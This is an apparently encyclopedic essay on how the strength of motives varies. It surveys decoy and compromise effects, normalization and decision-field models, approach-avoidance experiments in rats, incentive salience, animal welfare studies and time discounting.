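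The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises a different problem. Suppose you choose coffee over peppermint tea for its taste, and the coffee comes in a red cup and the tea in a blue one. A model in which only the colour of the cup motivates you would predict your choice just as well, even though the colour is not your reason. We could test this by swapping the cups. But if coffee always came in red cups, we could never tell from your choices which property mattered.

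The general claim that people choose for reasons is therefore empty, but a specific account of someone's reasons is not, provided it lists the properties in advance. To identify these properties, Dietrich and List would also use evidence other than choices, such as what people say and how their brains respond. They suggest that people may know better what they care about in a given context than what made them care about it. William could probably tell us that he took the banana for its size, but he might not realize that the smell of chocolate had made him forget his manners.

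## The view that options are valued by comparison with one another

Dietrich and List could explain a decoy's pull by supposing that "better than the decoy" is one of a renter's reasons for taking flat A. Other researchers think no extra reason is needed. On their view, the brain values each option by comparing it with the others, so adding or removing one changes the values of the rest, even if the renter learns nothing and cares about the same things as before. A motive's strength would then really depend on the available options. The diner might want apple tart less when it is offered beside his favourite cake than beside a bowl of prunes.

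### Rescaling by the range

In the simplest version, the brain rescales each attribute so that the worst option on the menu scores 0 and the best scores 1:

rescaled score = (score − lowest on the menu) / (highest on the menu − lowest on the menu).

This is range normalization. Suppose flat A scores 8 out of 10 for rent and 3 for travelling time, while flat B scores 3 and 8. A is the best on rent and the worst on travel, so its total is 1 + 0 = 1. B's total is 0 + 1 = 1, and the flats tie. The landlord then adds a decoy that scores 7 and 2. Scores for travel now run from 2 to 8, so A is no longer the worst:

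A = 1 + (3 − 2)/6 ≈ 1.17

B = 0 + (8 − 2)/6 = 1.

B is still five points better than A on travel, but those five points used to be the whole range and are now five-sixths of it.

A decoy that scores 7 and 3 is also worse than A, though only on rent. It stretches neither range, so the model predicts that A and B stay tied. In a 1982 experiment, Huber and colleagues tried decoys in both of these positions and in two others. They asked 153 business students to choose between beers, cars, restaurants and other products that differed on two attributes. The target beer cost $1.80 for a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50, while its competitor cost $2.60 and was rated 70. A decoy at $1.80 with a rating of 40 stretched the range of quality, while one at $2.20 with a rating of 50 stretched neither range. The table converts the four positions into scores for the flats.

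| Decoy's scores (rent, travel) | A's lead according to the range model | Target's average gain in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 2 | 0.17 | 13 points |
| 8 and 1 | 0.29 | 13 points |
| 7 and 2 | 0.17 | 8 points |
| 7 and 3 | 0 | 4 points (not significant) |

The model correctly predicts that the decoy at 7 and 3 has the smallest effect. But it also predicts that the decoy at 8 and 1 has the largest, and that decoy's effect was no larger than that of the one at 8 and 2. Huber and colleagues concluded that stretching the range couldn't fully explain the results. They suggested that closeness to the target might matter too, since the least effective decoy was also nearest to the competitor.

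Soltani, De Martino and Camerer (2012), in *A Range-Normalization Model of Context-Dependent Choice*, gave a biological reason for rescaling. A neuron can fire at most a few hundred times a second, so neurons that represent an attribute would have to adjust the range of values they respond to in order to keep the options on a menu distinguishable. They tested this with gambles. For each participant, they first found how large a prize made a 30% chance of winning it as attractive as a 70% chance of $20. They then showed the participant both gambles and a third for eight seconds, removed one of the three, and gave the participant two seconds to choose between the remaining two.

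People chose one of the pair more often when the third gamble was worse than it in both respects, and less often when the third gamble was better than it in both respects. The range model predicts both results. For example, if a renter sees a flat that scores 9 and 4 but learns that someone has already taken it, the range for rent grows to 6, so A falls to 5/6 while B stays at 1. In other experiments with phantom decoys, however, people have sometimes been more likely to choose the option that the phantom beats.

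The range model and a model that Amos Tversky and Itamar Simonson proposed in 1993 differ on how a decoy's distance changes its effect. In Tversky and Simonson's model, an option's score against another is its advantages as a fraction of all the differences between the two. A scores 1 against any decoy that is worse in both respects. Against the decoy at 7 and 2, B is better by 6 in one respect and worse by 4 in the other, so it scores 0.6. If the decoy moves away to 6 and 1, B is better by 7 and worse by 3, and its score rises to 0.7. A's lead therefore shrinks from 0.4 to 0.3, whereas in the range model it grows from 0.17 to 0.29. Soltani and colleagues found strong effects from distant decoys and no significant effect from close ones, which favours the range model. They also assumed a limit to how flat a neuron's response can become, in which case the effect should level off for very distant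 decoys. That might explain why the more extreme decoys of 1982 had no greater effect, but Soltani and colleagues didn't test very distant decoys.

In an experiment on risky choice, Castillo (2017) found that people gave more weight to an attribute when its range grew. This conflicts with range normalization, under which a given difference should count for less as the range grows. The extended model in *Combinations of low-level and high-level neural processes account for distinct patterns* (2019) lets the weight of each attribute depend on how the three gambles compare. It can fit more patterns of choice, but it is also harder to refute.

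In its basic form, the range model explains only one of the three menu effects. Suppose the landlord adds a flat that scores 10 for rent and 1 for travel, which makes A the middle option. The scores for rent now run from 3 to 10 and those for travel from 1 to 8, so A's total is 5/7 + 2/7 = 1. B and the new flat also have a total of 1, so the model predicts no compromise effect.

Using ranks instead of ranges doesn't help. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik, 2026) analyzes a rule that, with three options, in effect gives 3 points for coming first on an attribute, 2 for second and 1 for third. With the decoy at 7 and 2, A gets 5 points and B gets 4, so the decoy favours A. With the flat at 10 and 1 instead, all three get 4 points, so the rule doesn't produce the compromise effect. Basu Mallik and colleagues prove that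 giving the attributes unequal attention can't produce it either, because whatever favours one extreme option over the middle one disfavours the other extreme. The rule also only partly explains the attraction effect in the decoy example. A overtakes B, but its share of the points falls from a half to five-twelfths, whereas in a violation of regularity its share would rise.

### Dividing by the total

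Another way to make values relative is to divide each one by a constant plus the sum of all the values on the menu:

v′(x) = v(x) / (σ + sum of v(y) over every option y on the menu).

Suppose two restaurants are worth 10 and 8 to someone, and the constant σ is 2. Their normalized values are 10/20 = 0.50 and 8/20 = 0.40. If a third restaurant worth 5 opens, these values fall to 10/25 = 0.40 and 8/25 = 0.32, and the gap between them narrows from 0.10 to 0.08. If random noise in the brain stays the same size, the person will more often pick the worse of the original two.

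This rule, divisive normalization, can't reverse the order of two options, because it divides both by the same number. It can make people choose less accurately, but it can't explain how a decoy turns a tie into a preference. Dividing each attribute separately can change the order, but in the example of the flats it wrongly favours B. The decoy's 7 for rent reduces A's advantage on rent more than its 2 for travel reduces B's advantage on travel. With σ at zero, A's total falls from 1 to about 0.68, while B's falls from 1 to about 0.78.

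In *Rationalizing Context-Dependent Preferences*, Webb, Glimcher and Louie (2013) worked out how divisive normalization would affect choice. They predict that larger menus, and menus with better alternatives, make choices more random and the best option less likely to be chosen.

The idea came from research on vision, where dividing a neuron's response by the activity of its neighbours explains many findings. Louie, Grattan and Glimcher (2011), in *Reward-value based gain control*, found a similar pattern for rewards. They recorded from neurons in the monkey parietal cortex that represent the value of looking at a particular place, and the neurons' activity also depended on the values of the other available places. Louie, Khaw and Glimcher (2013), in *Normalization is a general neural mechanism for context-dependent decision making*, extended the account to behaviour and reported that choices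 between two options became less accurate as the value of a third increased.

In *Value-based attention but not divisive normalization influence decisions with multiple alternatives*, Gluth, Kern and colleagues (2020) failed to replicate that result. They concluded that a valuable third option affects decisions by drawing attention rather than by shrinking the values of the others. In a commentary, Summerfield and Dumbalska (2020) called the new data valuable but considered the question open.

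Related experiments haven't settled whether a third option makes decisions worse or better. *Consistent patterns of distractor effects during decision making* (2020) reports both effects in data from three sites. *Intraparietal stimulation disrupts negative distractor effects in human multi-alternative decision-making* (2023) links the harmful effect to a region of the parietal cortex, but notes that there is little agreement on whether the third option helps or harms. In *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice* (2022), Cao and Tsetsos raise a more basic problem, which is that the third option's apparent effect in the earlier data was confounded with the difference in value between the two available options. If the pairs that appear with a good third option happen to be closer in value, people will make more mistakes on them even if the third option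 has no effect.

The two rules are easier to compare in experiments on learning. Suppose someone learns by trial and error about a pair of options that pay 10 and 50, and separately about a trio that pay 10, 30 and 50. Range normalization gives the best option in each group a value of 1. Divisive normalization, with σ at zero, gives it 50/60 ≈ 0.83 in the pair and 50/90 ≈ 0.56 in the trio. Under divisive normalization, if she later chooses between the two options that pay 50, she should prefer the one from the pair.

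In *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* (2023), Bavard and Palminteri varied the number of options and the range of rewards in this way. Several of their results went against the divisive rule, and the range rule did better. They point out that evidence for divisive normalization is strong in perception but scant in the brain areas that represent value. *Free choice shapes normalized value signals in medial orbitofrontal cortex* (2018) does report divisive normalization of value in a frontal region involved in decisions, to an extent that depends on the context of the choice.

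### Decision field theory

Range and divisive rules assign values to the options on a menu in a single step. Decision field theory, which Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993, describes how a preference builds up while someone is deciding. In 2001, they and Robert Roe extended it to menus of three or more options.

In the extended theory, a person attends to one attribute at a time, and her attention shifts unpredictably between them. At each moment, she compares every option with the average of the others on that attribute. The difference, called the valence, goes into a running total for the option, and she chooses whichever option's total reaches a threshold first. The total P for option i changes by the rule

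Pᵢ(t + 1) = s·Pᵢ(t) + Vᵢ(t + 1) − (sum of cᵢⱼ·Pⱼ(t) over every other option j).

V is the valence. The number s, usually a little below 1, determines how slowly earlier comparisons fade from memory. The numbers cᵢⱼ determine how strongly each option inhibits the others, and are larger for more similar options.

With flats A and B and the decoy at 7 and 2, the valences are:

| Attention is on | Flat A | Flat B | Decoy |
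|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 8 − 5 = 3 | 3 − 7.5 = −4.5 | 7 − 5.5 = 1.5 |
| Travel | 3 − 5 = −2 | 8 − 2.5 = 5.5 | 2 − 5.5 = −3.5 |
| Each half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

Comparison alone leaves A and B tied on average, but inhibition breaks the tie. The decoy's total tends to fall below zero, so subtracting a fraction of it from A's total raises A's total. For example, if c is 0.1 for A and the decoy, and the decoy's total is −5, A gains 0.5 at that step. B gains much less because it has little in common with the decoy, and this difference produces the attraction effect.

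The similarity effect comes from the renter's shifts of attention. If the landlord adds a near copy of A instead of the decoy, A and the copy both gain while she is thinking about rent, and B gains while she is thinking about travel. A and the copy therefore compete for her choice when she thinks mostly about rent, but B has no such competitor when she thinks mostly about travel.

In the compromise effect, the middle option resembles both extremes, while the extremes barely resemble each other. The middle option suppresses both extremes when it is ahead, and both can rise when it falls behind. The extremes therefore tend to do well at the same times and split the choices made then, while the middle option tends to do well when neither extreme is a strong competitor.

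The theory produces all three effects with one set of parameters. It also predicts that the attraction and compromise effects grow as people deliberate longer, because inhibition takes time to build up. If the effects came from a quick rule of thumb, they should instead grow when people are in a hurry. Experiments have found that longer deliberation strengthens these effects and time pressure weakens them.

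It is less clear how the brain would implement the theory. Firing rates can't fall below zero as totals can, so neurons would need a resting level that the activity for a poor option could drop below.

Dumbalska, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A map of decoy influence in human multialternative choice*, argue that one principle is enough to explain all three effects. They measured how a decoy's influence varied with its position, and a very simple model reproduced the whole pattern. In the model, an option's attribute values shift away from those of its rivals. A decoy slightly worse than A would make A look better on both rent and travel, but would make B look better on travel and worse on rent. They also found that people who show one of the effects tend to show the others in a predictable way, as one would expect if the effects had a common origin.

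### Which options people compare

In *Attentional Dynamics Explain the Elusive Nature of Context Effects*, Trueblood, Liu and colleagues propose a model without inhibition, in which people compare two options at a time on one attribute. During each comparison, the better option gains in proportion to the difference and the worse one loses the same amount. The main assumption is that people spend longer comparing options that are close on the attribute, perhaps because these are harder to tell apart.

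A beats the decoy by 1 on rent and by 1 on travel. B loses to the decoy by 4 on rent and beats it by 6 on travel. If every comparison lasted one second, A and B would each gain 2 from the decoy. Suppose instead that a difference of 1 holds the renter's attention for 0.8 seconds, a difference of 4 for 0.45 seconds and a difference of 6 for 0.3 seconds. A then gains 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, and B gains (6 × 0.3) − (4 × 0.45) = 0. The comparisons between A and B cancel out, so A has the higher total.

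The compromise and similarity effects arise differently. No option gains on average, but in simulations the favoured option's total fluctuated more than the others' totals, so it was more likely to reach the threshold first.

The model predicts that the attraction and compromise effects would reverse if people instead spent longer on dissimilar options. Trueblood and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 318 people, who chose which of three businesses to invest in after seeing ratings from two financial advisers. Before each choice, participants had to find either the most similar or the most dissimilar pair of scores from each adviser. The table gives the target's share of the choices that went to either the target or the competitor. A share above 50% is the usual effect, and a share below 50% is a reversal.

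| Effect | After finding similar pairs | After finding dissimilar pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction | 55% | 47% |
| Similarity | 53% | 54% |
| Compromise | 62% | 56% |

The attraction effect disappeared as predicted, but 47% is too close to 50% to count as a clear reversal. The compromise effect didn't reverse at all. The experimenters also coloured the scores of the pair that participants had to find and left them coloured during the choice, so people may simply have favoured the highlighted businesses.

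Layout seems to matter too. When participants had looked for dissimilar pairs, the compromise effect was clear only if the target was in the middle row of the table. Trueblood and colleagues also reanalyzed a 2015 experiment in which 75 people judged which of three rectangles was largest. The target's share was 63% when the order on the screen was decoy, target, competitor, but 37% when the target and competitor changed places, a strong reversal. Trueblood and colleagues suggest that people mostly compare neighbours, so the option in the middle gets more attention. If so, what an option is worth to someone depends on the order of the options as well as on which options are available, because changing the order changes the comparisons people make.

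Attention can also produce menu effects without comparative valuation. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (Li, Tang and Zhang, 2026) models people who have a fixed ranking but overlook some options, and for whom noticing one option can bring another to mind. Suppose a shopper prefers car A to car B and has a 50% chance of noticing any given car, so she buys A half the time. If a cheap lookalike is added that always makes her think of A when she notices it, she overlooks both the lookalike and A only 25% of the time. A's share then rises to 75%, which violates regularity. This explanation suits a market with dozens of cars better than an experiment with three options side by side on a screen, but it means that a violation of regularity isn't enough to show that people value options relative to one another.

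### An efficient use of limited neurons

Some neuroscientists think relative valuation is a reasonable way to use a brain with limited capacity, even though a decoy nobody wants shouldn't affect the choice between the other options if the aim is to pick the best one. Suppose a group of neurons can signal 100 distinguishable levels of value. If the levels had to cover everything from nothing to a house worth $1,000,000, each would span $10,000, and every cup of coffee would fall in the same level. If the neurons readjust to cover $2 to $5 when the person is in a café, each level spans 3 cents.

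According to the efficient coding hypothesis, neurons adapt to their circumstances to use their whole range of firing rates. The hypothesis began as a theory of the senses, and Louie and Glimcher (2012) applied it to value. Some of the support comes from changes over time rather than changes to the menu. *Multiple timescales of normalized value coding underlie adaptive choice behavior* (2018) reports that monkeys' choices adapted to the rewards they had recently received, in a way that fits the hypothesis. Range normalization also takes little computation, as Soltani and colleagues point out. The brain needs only the highest and lowest score on each attribute, whereas comparing every pair would take 3 comparisons for three options and 45 for ten.

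These arguments justify readjusting, but the attraction effect itself is not efficient. A limited range is best used for the differences that matter to the choice. A decoy that nobody would take uses up part of the range for travel, which blurs the difference between A and B on travel but leaves their difference on rent as sharp as before. The resulting bias towards A is a side effect, whereas in the model of Howes and colleagues a decoy helps people choose the better bet.

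Relative values can also mislead someone who carries them from one setting to another. Suppose a person learns about two options that pay 1 and 2 and, separately, about two that pay 10 and 20. If she remembers only how each option compared with its partner, she remembers the one that pays 2 as the better of its pair and the one that pays 10 as the worse. Offered a choice between those two, she would take the 2. Someone who recorded every reward on one fixed scale wouldn't make this mistake, but would find it harder to tell 1 from 2.

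## The view that bodily state, cues and nearness set the strength of a motive

A diner may want dessert more on Tuesday than on Monday, even if the menu is the same, because he has skipped lunch or because the dessert trolley has stopped beside him. Comparison between the options can't explain this, since the options haven't changed. A tradition that goes back to the psychology of the 1930s explains it by treating the strength of a motive as a quantity that changes from moment to moment, depending on the state of the body, the cues present, and how near the goal is in space or time.

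### Forces that grow with nearness

Kurt Lewin, a German-American psychologist, described behaviour as the result of forces acting on a person at a given moment. How strongly an object attracts or repels a person depends on what that person needs. Someone who has a letter to post notices every postbox, but once she has posted it she walks past them. Lewin also held that these forces weaken with distance, and that repulsion weakens faster than attraction. His example was a small boy whose toy swan lies at the edge of the waves. The boy runs towards it from up the beach, but when he gets close the waves frighten him and he backs away.

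The American psychologist Neal Miller turned this idea into a testable theory. He assumed that the tendency to approach a goal and the tendency to avoid a danger both grow as an animal gets closer, that avoidance grows more steeply, and that the animal follows the stronger tendency. In 1948, Judson Brown measured the two tendencies by putting rats in a harness and recording how hard they pulled when he briefly held them back in an alley. One group of hungry rats had learned to expect food at the end of the alley, and another group had learned to expect a shock there.

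| Distance from the end | Pull towards food | Pull away from shock |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 57 g | 198 g |
| 170 cm | 41 g | 2 g |

If we join these points with straight lines, the lines cross about 140 cm from the end, where both pulls are about 44 g. A rat that expected both food and a shock should therefore run towards the end, stop about 140 cm from it, and retreat if it was any closer. Miller's rats behaved roughly like this when they had eaten and received shocks in the same place.

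If greater hunger adds 50 g to the pull towards food at every distance, the lines cross at about 100 cm, where both pulls are about 99 g. The hungrier rat gets closer to the food, but it is also more frightened when it stops. For this reason, Miller thought it was usually better to reduce a nervous patient's fear than to urge the patient on.

Brown's method partly meets Thomas Reid's demand for a measure of strength that doesn't depend on which motive wins. Brown measured the pull of each motive in rats that had only that motive, which lets us predict what a rat with both will do. The prediction could fail, for instance if fear dulls hunger when a rat has both. The method also works only for motives that pull along the same line, so it wouldn't help Reid compare money with fame.

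### Testing whether an action depends on its outcome

We can't tell from the force of a rat's pull whether the rat wants the food or runs down the alley out of habit. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published a way to find out in 1981. Their rats pressed a lever to earn one kind of food and received another kind regardless of what they did. Then, away from the lever, Adams and Dickinson made the rats ill after the rats had eaten one of the two foods, so the rats came to reject that food. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again but gave them no food.

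Rats that had come to reject the food they used to earn pressed the lever less than rats that had come to reject the free food. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference. No food arrived during the test, so the rats couldn't discover that pressing now led to food they disliked. They must have combined what they remembered about the lever with the food's new value, which makes their pressing goal-directed.

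In 1982, Adams found that rats with extensive training kept pressing a lever for food after he had devalued the food. So frequent pressing isn't enough to show a strong motive, because a habit can outlast the motive that produced it. It is less clear how far this applies to people. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce habits in people through long training.

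Even goal-directed actions don't always respond to hunger at once. In 1992, Bernard Balleine trained well-fed rats to press a lever for food. When the rats were later hungry, they pressed more only if they had previously eaten that food while hungry. They seemed to need to learn that the food was better when they were hungry.

### "Wanting" and "liking"

The attraction of a cue can change quickly when the body's state changes. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces this idea to two psychologists. In the 1970s, Dalbir Bindra proposed that a cue for a reward takes on some of the reward's attraction. In the 1980s, Frederick Toates added that the strength of this attraction depends on the body's current state. The smell of a bakery, for example, attracts a hungry passer-by but not one who has just eaten.

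Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson developed this into the theory of incentive salience. They call the pull of a reward or its cue "wanting", in quotation marks because it needn't involve a conscious desire. They distinguish it from "liking", the pleasure of receiving the reward. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), they concluded that the brain chemical dopamine produces "wanting" rather than pleasure or learning. One reason was that rats still showed pleasure at sweet tastes after losing their dopamine systems. Researchers judge that a rat likes a taste if it sticks out its tongue and licks its paws, and that it finds the taste disgusting if it gapes.

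In *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, Berridge and Robinson argue that addiction is mainly an excess of "wanting". An addict may therefore feel a strong urge to take a drug that he no longer enjoys much.

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, expressed the theory in mathematical form. Each cue has a value V that the animal has learned, and a factor κ (kappa) represents its present state. For a cue that comes just before its reward, the momentary value is one of these:

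κ × V, or V + log κ.

When κ is 1, both formulas give the learned value. A κ above 1 represents an appetite, and a κ below 1 represents having had enough. Each appetite has its own κ, so a lack of salt makes salt cues, but not sugar cues, more attractive.

Multiplication works when the state makes an attractive cue more or less attractive, but not when it makes a nasty cue attractive. Suppose a cue for very salty water has a learned value of −1.3 and κ rises to 5. Multiplying gives −6.5, but adding log 5 ≈ 1.6 gives about 0.3. Multiplying by a negative number would make nasty options attractive, but it would also reverse their order. Three salt solutions worth −0.5, −1 and −1.5 would become 0.5, 1 and 1.5, so the nastiest would become the best. Adding 2 to each gives 1.5, 1 and 0.5, which keeps the original order.

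### A cue that changed overnight

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested whether a bodily need could make a repellent cue attractive. Twelve rats learned that when one metal lever came out of the wall, with a sound, water about three times as salty as the sea would flow into their mouths through a tube. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. The rats nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

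After at least 50 such pairings, overnight injections made the rats short of sodium, a state they had never experienced. The next day the levers appeared without salt or sugar. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, then sniffed and nibbled it. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change.

This is hard to explain if a cue attracts an animal only because of the rewards that have followed it. The salt had always tasted disgusting to the rats, and they hadn't tasted it since their state changed. When their sodium levels recovered, the lever lost most of its attraction, even though they again hadn't tasted salt that strong in the meantime.

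The experiment doesn't separate "wanting" from "liking", because over 80% of the rats also showed signs of pleasure when they saw the salt lever. Robinson and Berridge accept that practice with the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to treat another lever as attractive. They also point out that in some earlier experiments, rats short of sodium didn't work for salt until they had tasted it again in that state. The cue itself seems to matter, since a new need may immediately change how strongly a cue attracts an animal, while the animal's plans still depend on how the reward tasted before.

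An experiment with amphetamine does more to separate the two. Rats learned that an early cue came before a late cue, which came before sugar. In the full version of the model, a cue's value is

κ × (the immediate reward) + γ × (the learned value of what comes next),

where γ, a number below 1, reduces the value of later events. If the sugar is worth 10 and γ is 0.9, the early cue is worth 9 and the late cue 10. If the drug raises κ to 2, the late cue becomes worth 20, but the early cue stays at 9 because no reward comes straight after it. Recordings from the ventral pallidum, a region that carries reward signals, fitted this pattern. As Zhang and colleagues report, the drug mainly increased the neurons' response to the late cue, and not to the early cue or the sugar.

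The model's weakness is that researchers infer κ from the behaviour it is supposed to explain instead of measuring it independently. They also choose between adding and multiplying according to whether the value changed sign. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* uses a model that avoids part of this problem by making the value of salt depend on how far the body is from its ideal level. If the ideal is 10 units of sodium, an animal with 4 benefits from 3 more, while an animal that already has 10 is worse off with 3 more. The change of sign then follows from the animal's sodium level, which could be measured in its blood.

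### Measuring strength by the price an animal pays

Researchers who study animal welfare need to know what captive animals miss most, and one way to find out is to measure how hard the animals will work for different things. Milius, in *Consumer survey*, describes how Georgia Mason and her colleagues at Oxford gave each of 16 mink a cage with seven extra chambers. One had a pool of water and another had a different new object each day, such as a traffic cone. The mink had to push against weights to get in. According to *Using economic techniques*, the weights ranged from nothing to more than a mink's body weight of about two kilograms, and each stayed in place for a week. The mink worked hardest to reach the swimming water.

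We could measure a mink's motivation by how often it visits a chamber when entry is easy, by how quickly its visits fall off as the door gets heavier, or by the heaviest door it will push. These measures can give different results. A mink may respond to a heavier door by visiting less often and staying longer, which looks like a weaker motive even if it wants what's inside as much as before. *Measuring behavioural priorities in captive animals* favours the heaviest door as the measure for this reason. As evidence that doesn't depend on the animals' choices, it also reports that mink produced more of the stress hormone cortisol when they couldn't reach food or swimming water, but not when they couldn't reach the other resources.

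In *Is out of sight out of mind?*, Warburton and Mason (2003) asked whether these measures depend on being able to see or smell the resource. Six mink could work for food, a bath, a toy or unpredictable social contact. They chose under two arrangements, one with cues from the resources present and one with the resources farther away and behind screens. Food ranked first in both, but the mink were less motivated to reach toys, and possibly social contact, when the cues were absent.

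Of the five measures, only the maximum price was the same in both arrangements. With six animals, the experiment could easily have missed a small change. But if the result is right, cues affected how readily a mink went to a resource but not the most effort it would make to reach it. Seeing a toy may remind a mink that it wants the toy without making it want the toy more.

*Social context affects the motivation of laboratory mice* (Sherwin, 2003) found that mice visited a running wheel less often when they had cage-mates beside them, but visited an empty space just as often.

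In *Pavlovian Processes in Consumer Choice*, Bushong, King and colleagues found that people would also pay more for an item when it was physically in front of them than when they saw only its name or a picture. They used the pricing procedure of Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, which rewards honest bids. In the mink study, however, cues had no effect on the heaviest door the mink would push. The two results may not conflict, because one study measured a single bid for a snack and the other measured a mink's limit over weeks of increasingly heavy doors.

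### Hunger when the animal learns

Alex Kacelnik's group at Oxford found that an animal's earlier state can affect its choice more than its state when it chooses. Starlings got identical food from two sources, one when they were hungry and the other after they had eaten. When they later chose between the sources, they preferred the one they had used while hungry. Pompilio and Kacelnik report in *State-dependent learning and suboptimal choice* that this happened whether or not the birds were hungry when they chose. Some birds preferred that source even when it made them wait longer for the food.

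Effort has a similar effect. *Modeling the Violation of Reward Maximization and Invariance in Reinforcement Schedules* describes starlings that preferred a signal they had earned with 16 short flights to one that had taken four, although the reward was the same. Hunger affects later preferences even in locusts. In *Locust research could tell us why Elvis preferred peanut butter sandwiches* (2006), locusts that had eaten peppermint-flavoured grass when hungry and lemon-flavoured grass when less hungry later preferred peppermint. When the researchers swapped the flavours, the locusts preferred lemon.

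Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and Monteiro (2022), in *Testing cognitive models of decision-making*, explain this by saying that animals give each option a value when they learn about it. A meal does a hungry animal more good, so the animal gives the source of that meal a higher value. When it later chooses, it just compares the stored values. In nature this probably works well. They conclude that the animals don't construct preferences when they choose, whereas Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people do. But both claims could be right, because the birds knew their options well and Slovic's claim is mainly about complex and unfamiliar decisions.

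The starlings' choices are consistent with the salt experiment, where the state at the time of the test changed the result, because both of the starlings' sources provided food. If hunger doubles stored values of 12 and 10, they become 24 and 20, and their order stays the same. Similarly, in *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, monkeys' preference scores stayed about the same whether they were hungry or not. Hunger should affect a choice between food and something else, such as water.

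Stored values also depend on what else was available when the animal learned. Starlings were offered options one at a time, with delays of 5 and 10 seconds in one setting and 10 and 20 seconds in another. When they later had a choice between the two 10-second options, they preferred the one that had been the better of its pair. The starlings also remembered the delays themselves. When the better option of one pair took 14 seconds and the worse option of the other took 10, they showed no preference, whereas an animal that remembered only relative values would have preferred the 14-second option.

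Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik argue in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* that an effect of hunger can be mistaken for an effect of the available options. If an extra option leaves birds better fed, they may choose differently because they are less hungry, even though the option itself does not affect how they value the others.

### Rewards that are close in time

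A reward can also gain strength as its date approaches. A common formula, called hyperbolic discounting, is

value = amount / (1 + k × delay),

where k measures how impatient the chooser is. Suppose k is 0.2 a day, and someone can have $50 today or $80 in five days. The $50 is worth 50 to her and the $80 is worth 80/2 = 40, so she takes the $50. Ten days earlier, the $50 was worth 50/3 ≈ 16.7 and the $80 was worth 80/4 = 20, so she would have chosen to wait. Her preference changes when the smaller sum is about three and a third days away. This could be why people sometimes commit themselves in advance.

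The reversal depends on the shape of the curve. If every day of delay reduced value by the same percentage, the two values would stay in the same ratio, and she would never change her mind just because time had passed.

In 1981, Leonard Green and colleagues found the reversal in pigeons choosing between a small amount of grain and a larger amount that came four seconds later. The pigeons usually took the small amount when it was two seconds away, but usually chose the larger one when they had to wait much longer for either.

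The evidence from people is less clear, because many experiments ask about near and distant rewards on the same day. In 2015, Yoram Halevy asked the same people again as the dates approached. About half of those who changed their minds had shown no special preference for immediate rewards at the start. Something else, such as new circumstances, may have changed their choices.

Bodily state can also strengthen the effect of nearness. In Zhang and colleagues' model, κ multiplies the immediate reward but not later ones, so an appetite makes an animal more impatient. Because each appetite has its own κ, a hungry person should become more impatient for food, but not necessarily for money.

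### Predicting what one will want

If the strength of a motive depends on a person's state, people who plan ahead have to predict how they will feel. In a study published in 1998, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen tested these predictions by asking office workers in Amsterdam to choose a snack for the following week. They asked some workers at a time of day when people tend to be hungry and others just after lunch, and the snack would arrive at one of those two times. The table gives the share who chose an unhealthy snack, such as a chocolate bar, over fruit.

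| State when choosing | Snack due at a hungry time | Snack due after lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Not hungry | 56% | 26% |

The workers expected hunger to matter, since more of them chose unhealthy snacks for a time when they would be hungry. But their hunger when choosing also affected their choices, although it would have passed by the time the snack arrived. When the snacks came, the workers were allowed to change their minds, and many who had chosen fruit switched to something unhealthy. George Loewenstein calls this kind of error an empathy gap. Someone in a "cold" state, such as having just eaten, underestimates how strongly a "hot" state like hunger will affect them, and someone in a hot state underestimates how different their preferences will be in a cold one.

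### Vivid images

David Hume suggested that nearness strengthens a motive because we imagine near things more vividly. Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, develops this into a general principle. When someone vividly sees or imagines something they associate with what they want, the feelings the desire produces grow most, and its power to motivate also grows substantially.

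His main historical example comes from Hume. The Athenian leader Themistocles had a plan to burn the other Greeks' ships and make Athens supreme at sea. To keep it secret, he told only Aristides, who informed the Athenians that the plan was very advantageous but very unjust. They unanimously rejected it. Hume doubted that this showed a passion for justice. "Advantage" is too general to picture, and he thought the Athenians might have voted differently if they had imagined the burning ships.

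We can't rerun the vote, and the Athenians may have cared about justice. Sinhababu's principle also allows for exceptions. Someone who wants to try a strange fruit will want it less after seeing another person eat it and fall ill. Sinhababu explains that the sight produces a new belief, which outweighs any immediate boost to the desire. This seems right, but a defender could explain away any failure of the principle the same way. A fair test would make the image more vivid without giving people new information, then measure how much they would pay.

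### Whether the desire itself changes

A critic could accept all of these findings and deny that desires themselves gain and lose strength. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person wants a child, Cecilia, to do well. The thought of a dog biting her makes him feel terrible, while the thought of her catching chickenpox bothers him much less, even if he thinks both would harm her about equally. The critic would say that the person has one lasting desire, which affects his feelings more in the first case.

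Only some theories of desire allow a desire's strength to stay constant while one of its effects varies. This is possible if a desire is a state that drives learning, or a state with many typical effects, but not if it is just a readiness to act, because any change in readiness is then a change in the desire.

The objection is convincing in Cecilia's case but less so for the rats, which shrank from the salt lever one day and nibbled it two days later. Nothing in their experience could have taught them that salt would help keep their sodium in balance, so the critic can't easily say that they always wanted that balance and wanted salt only as a means to it. A better reply is that they had a lasting disposition to want salt whenever they were short of sodium. That may well be true, but we would still need to know a rat's sodium level to tell how much it wants salt today.

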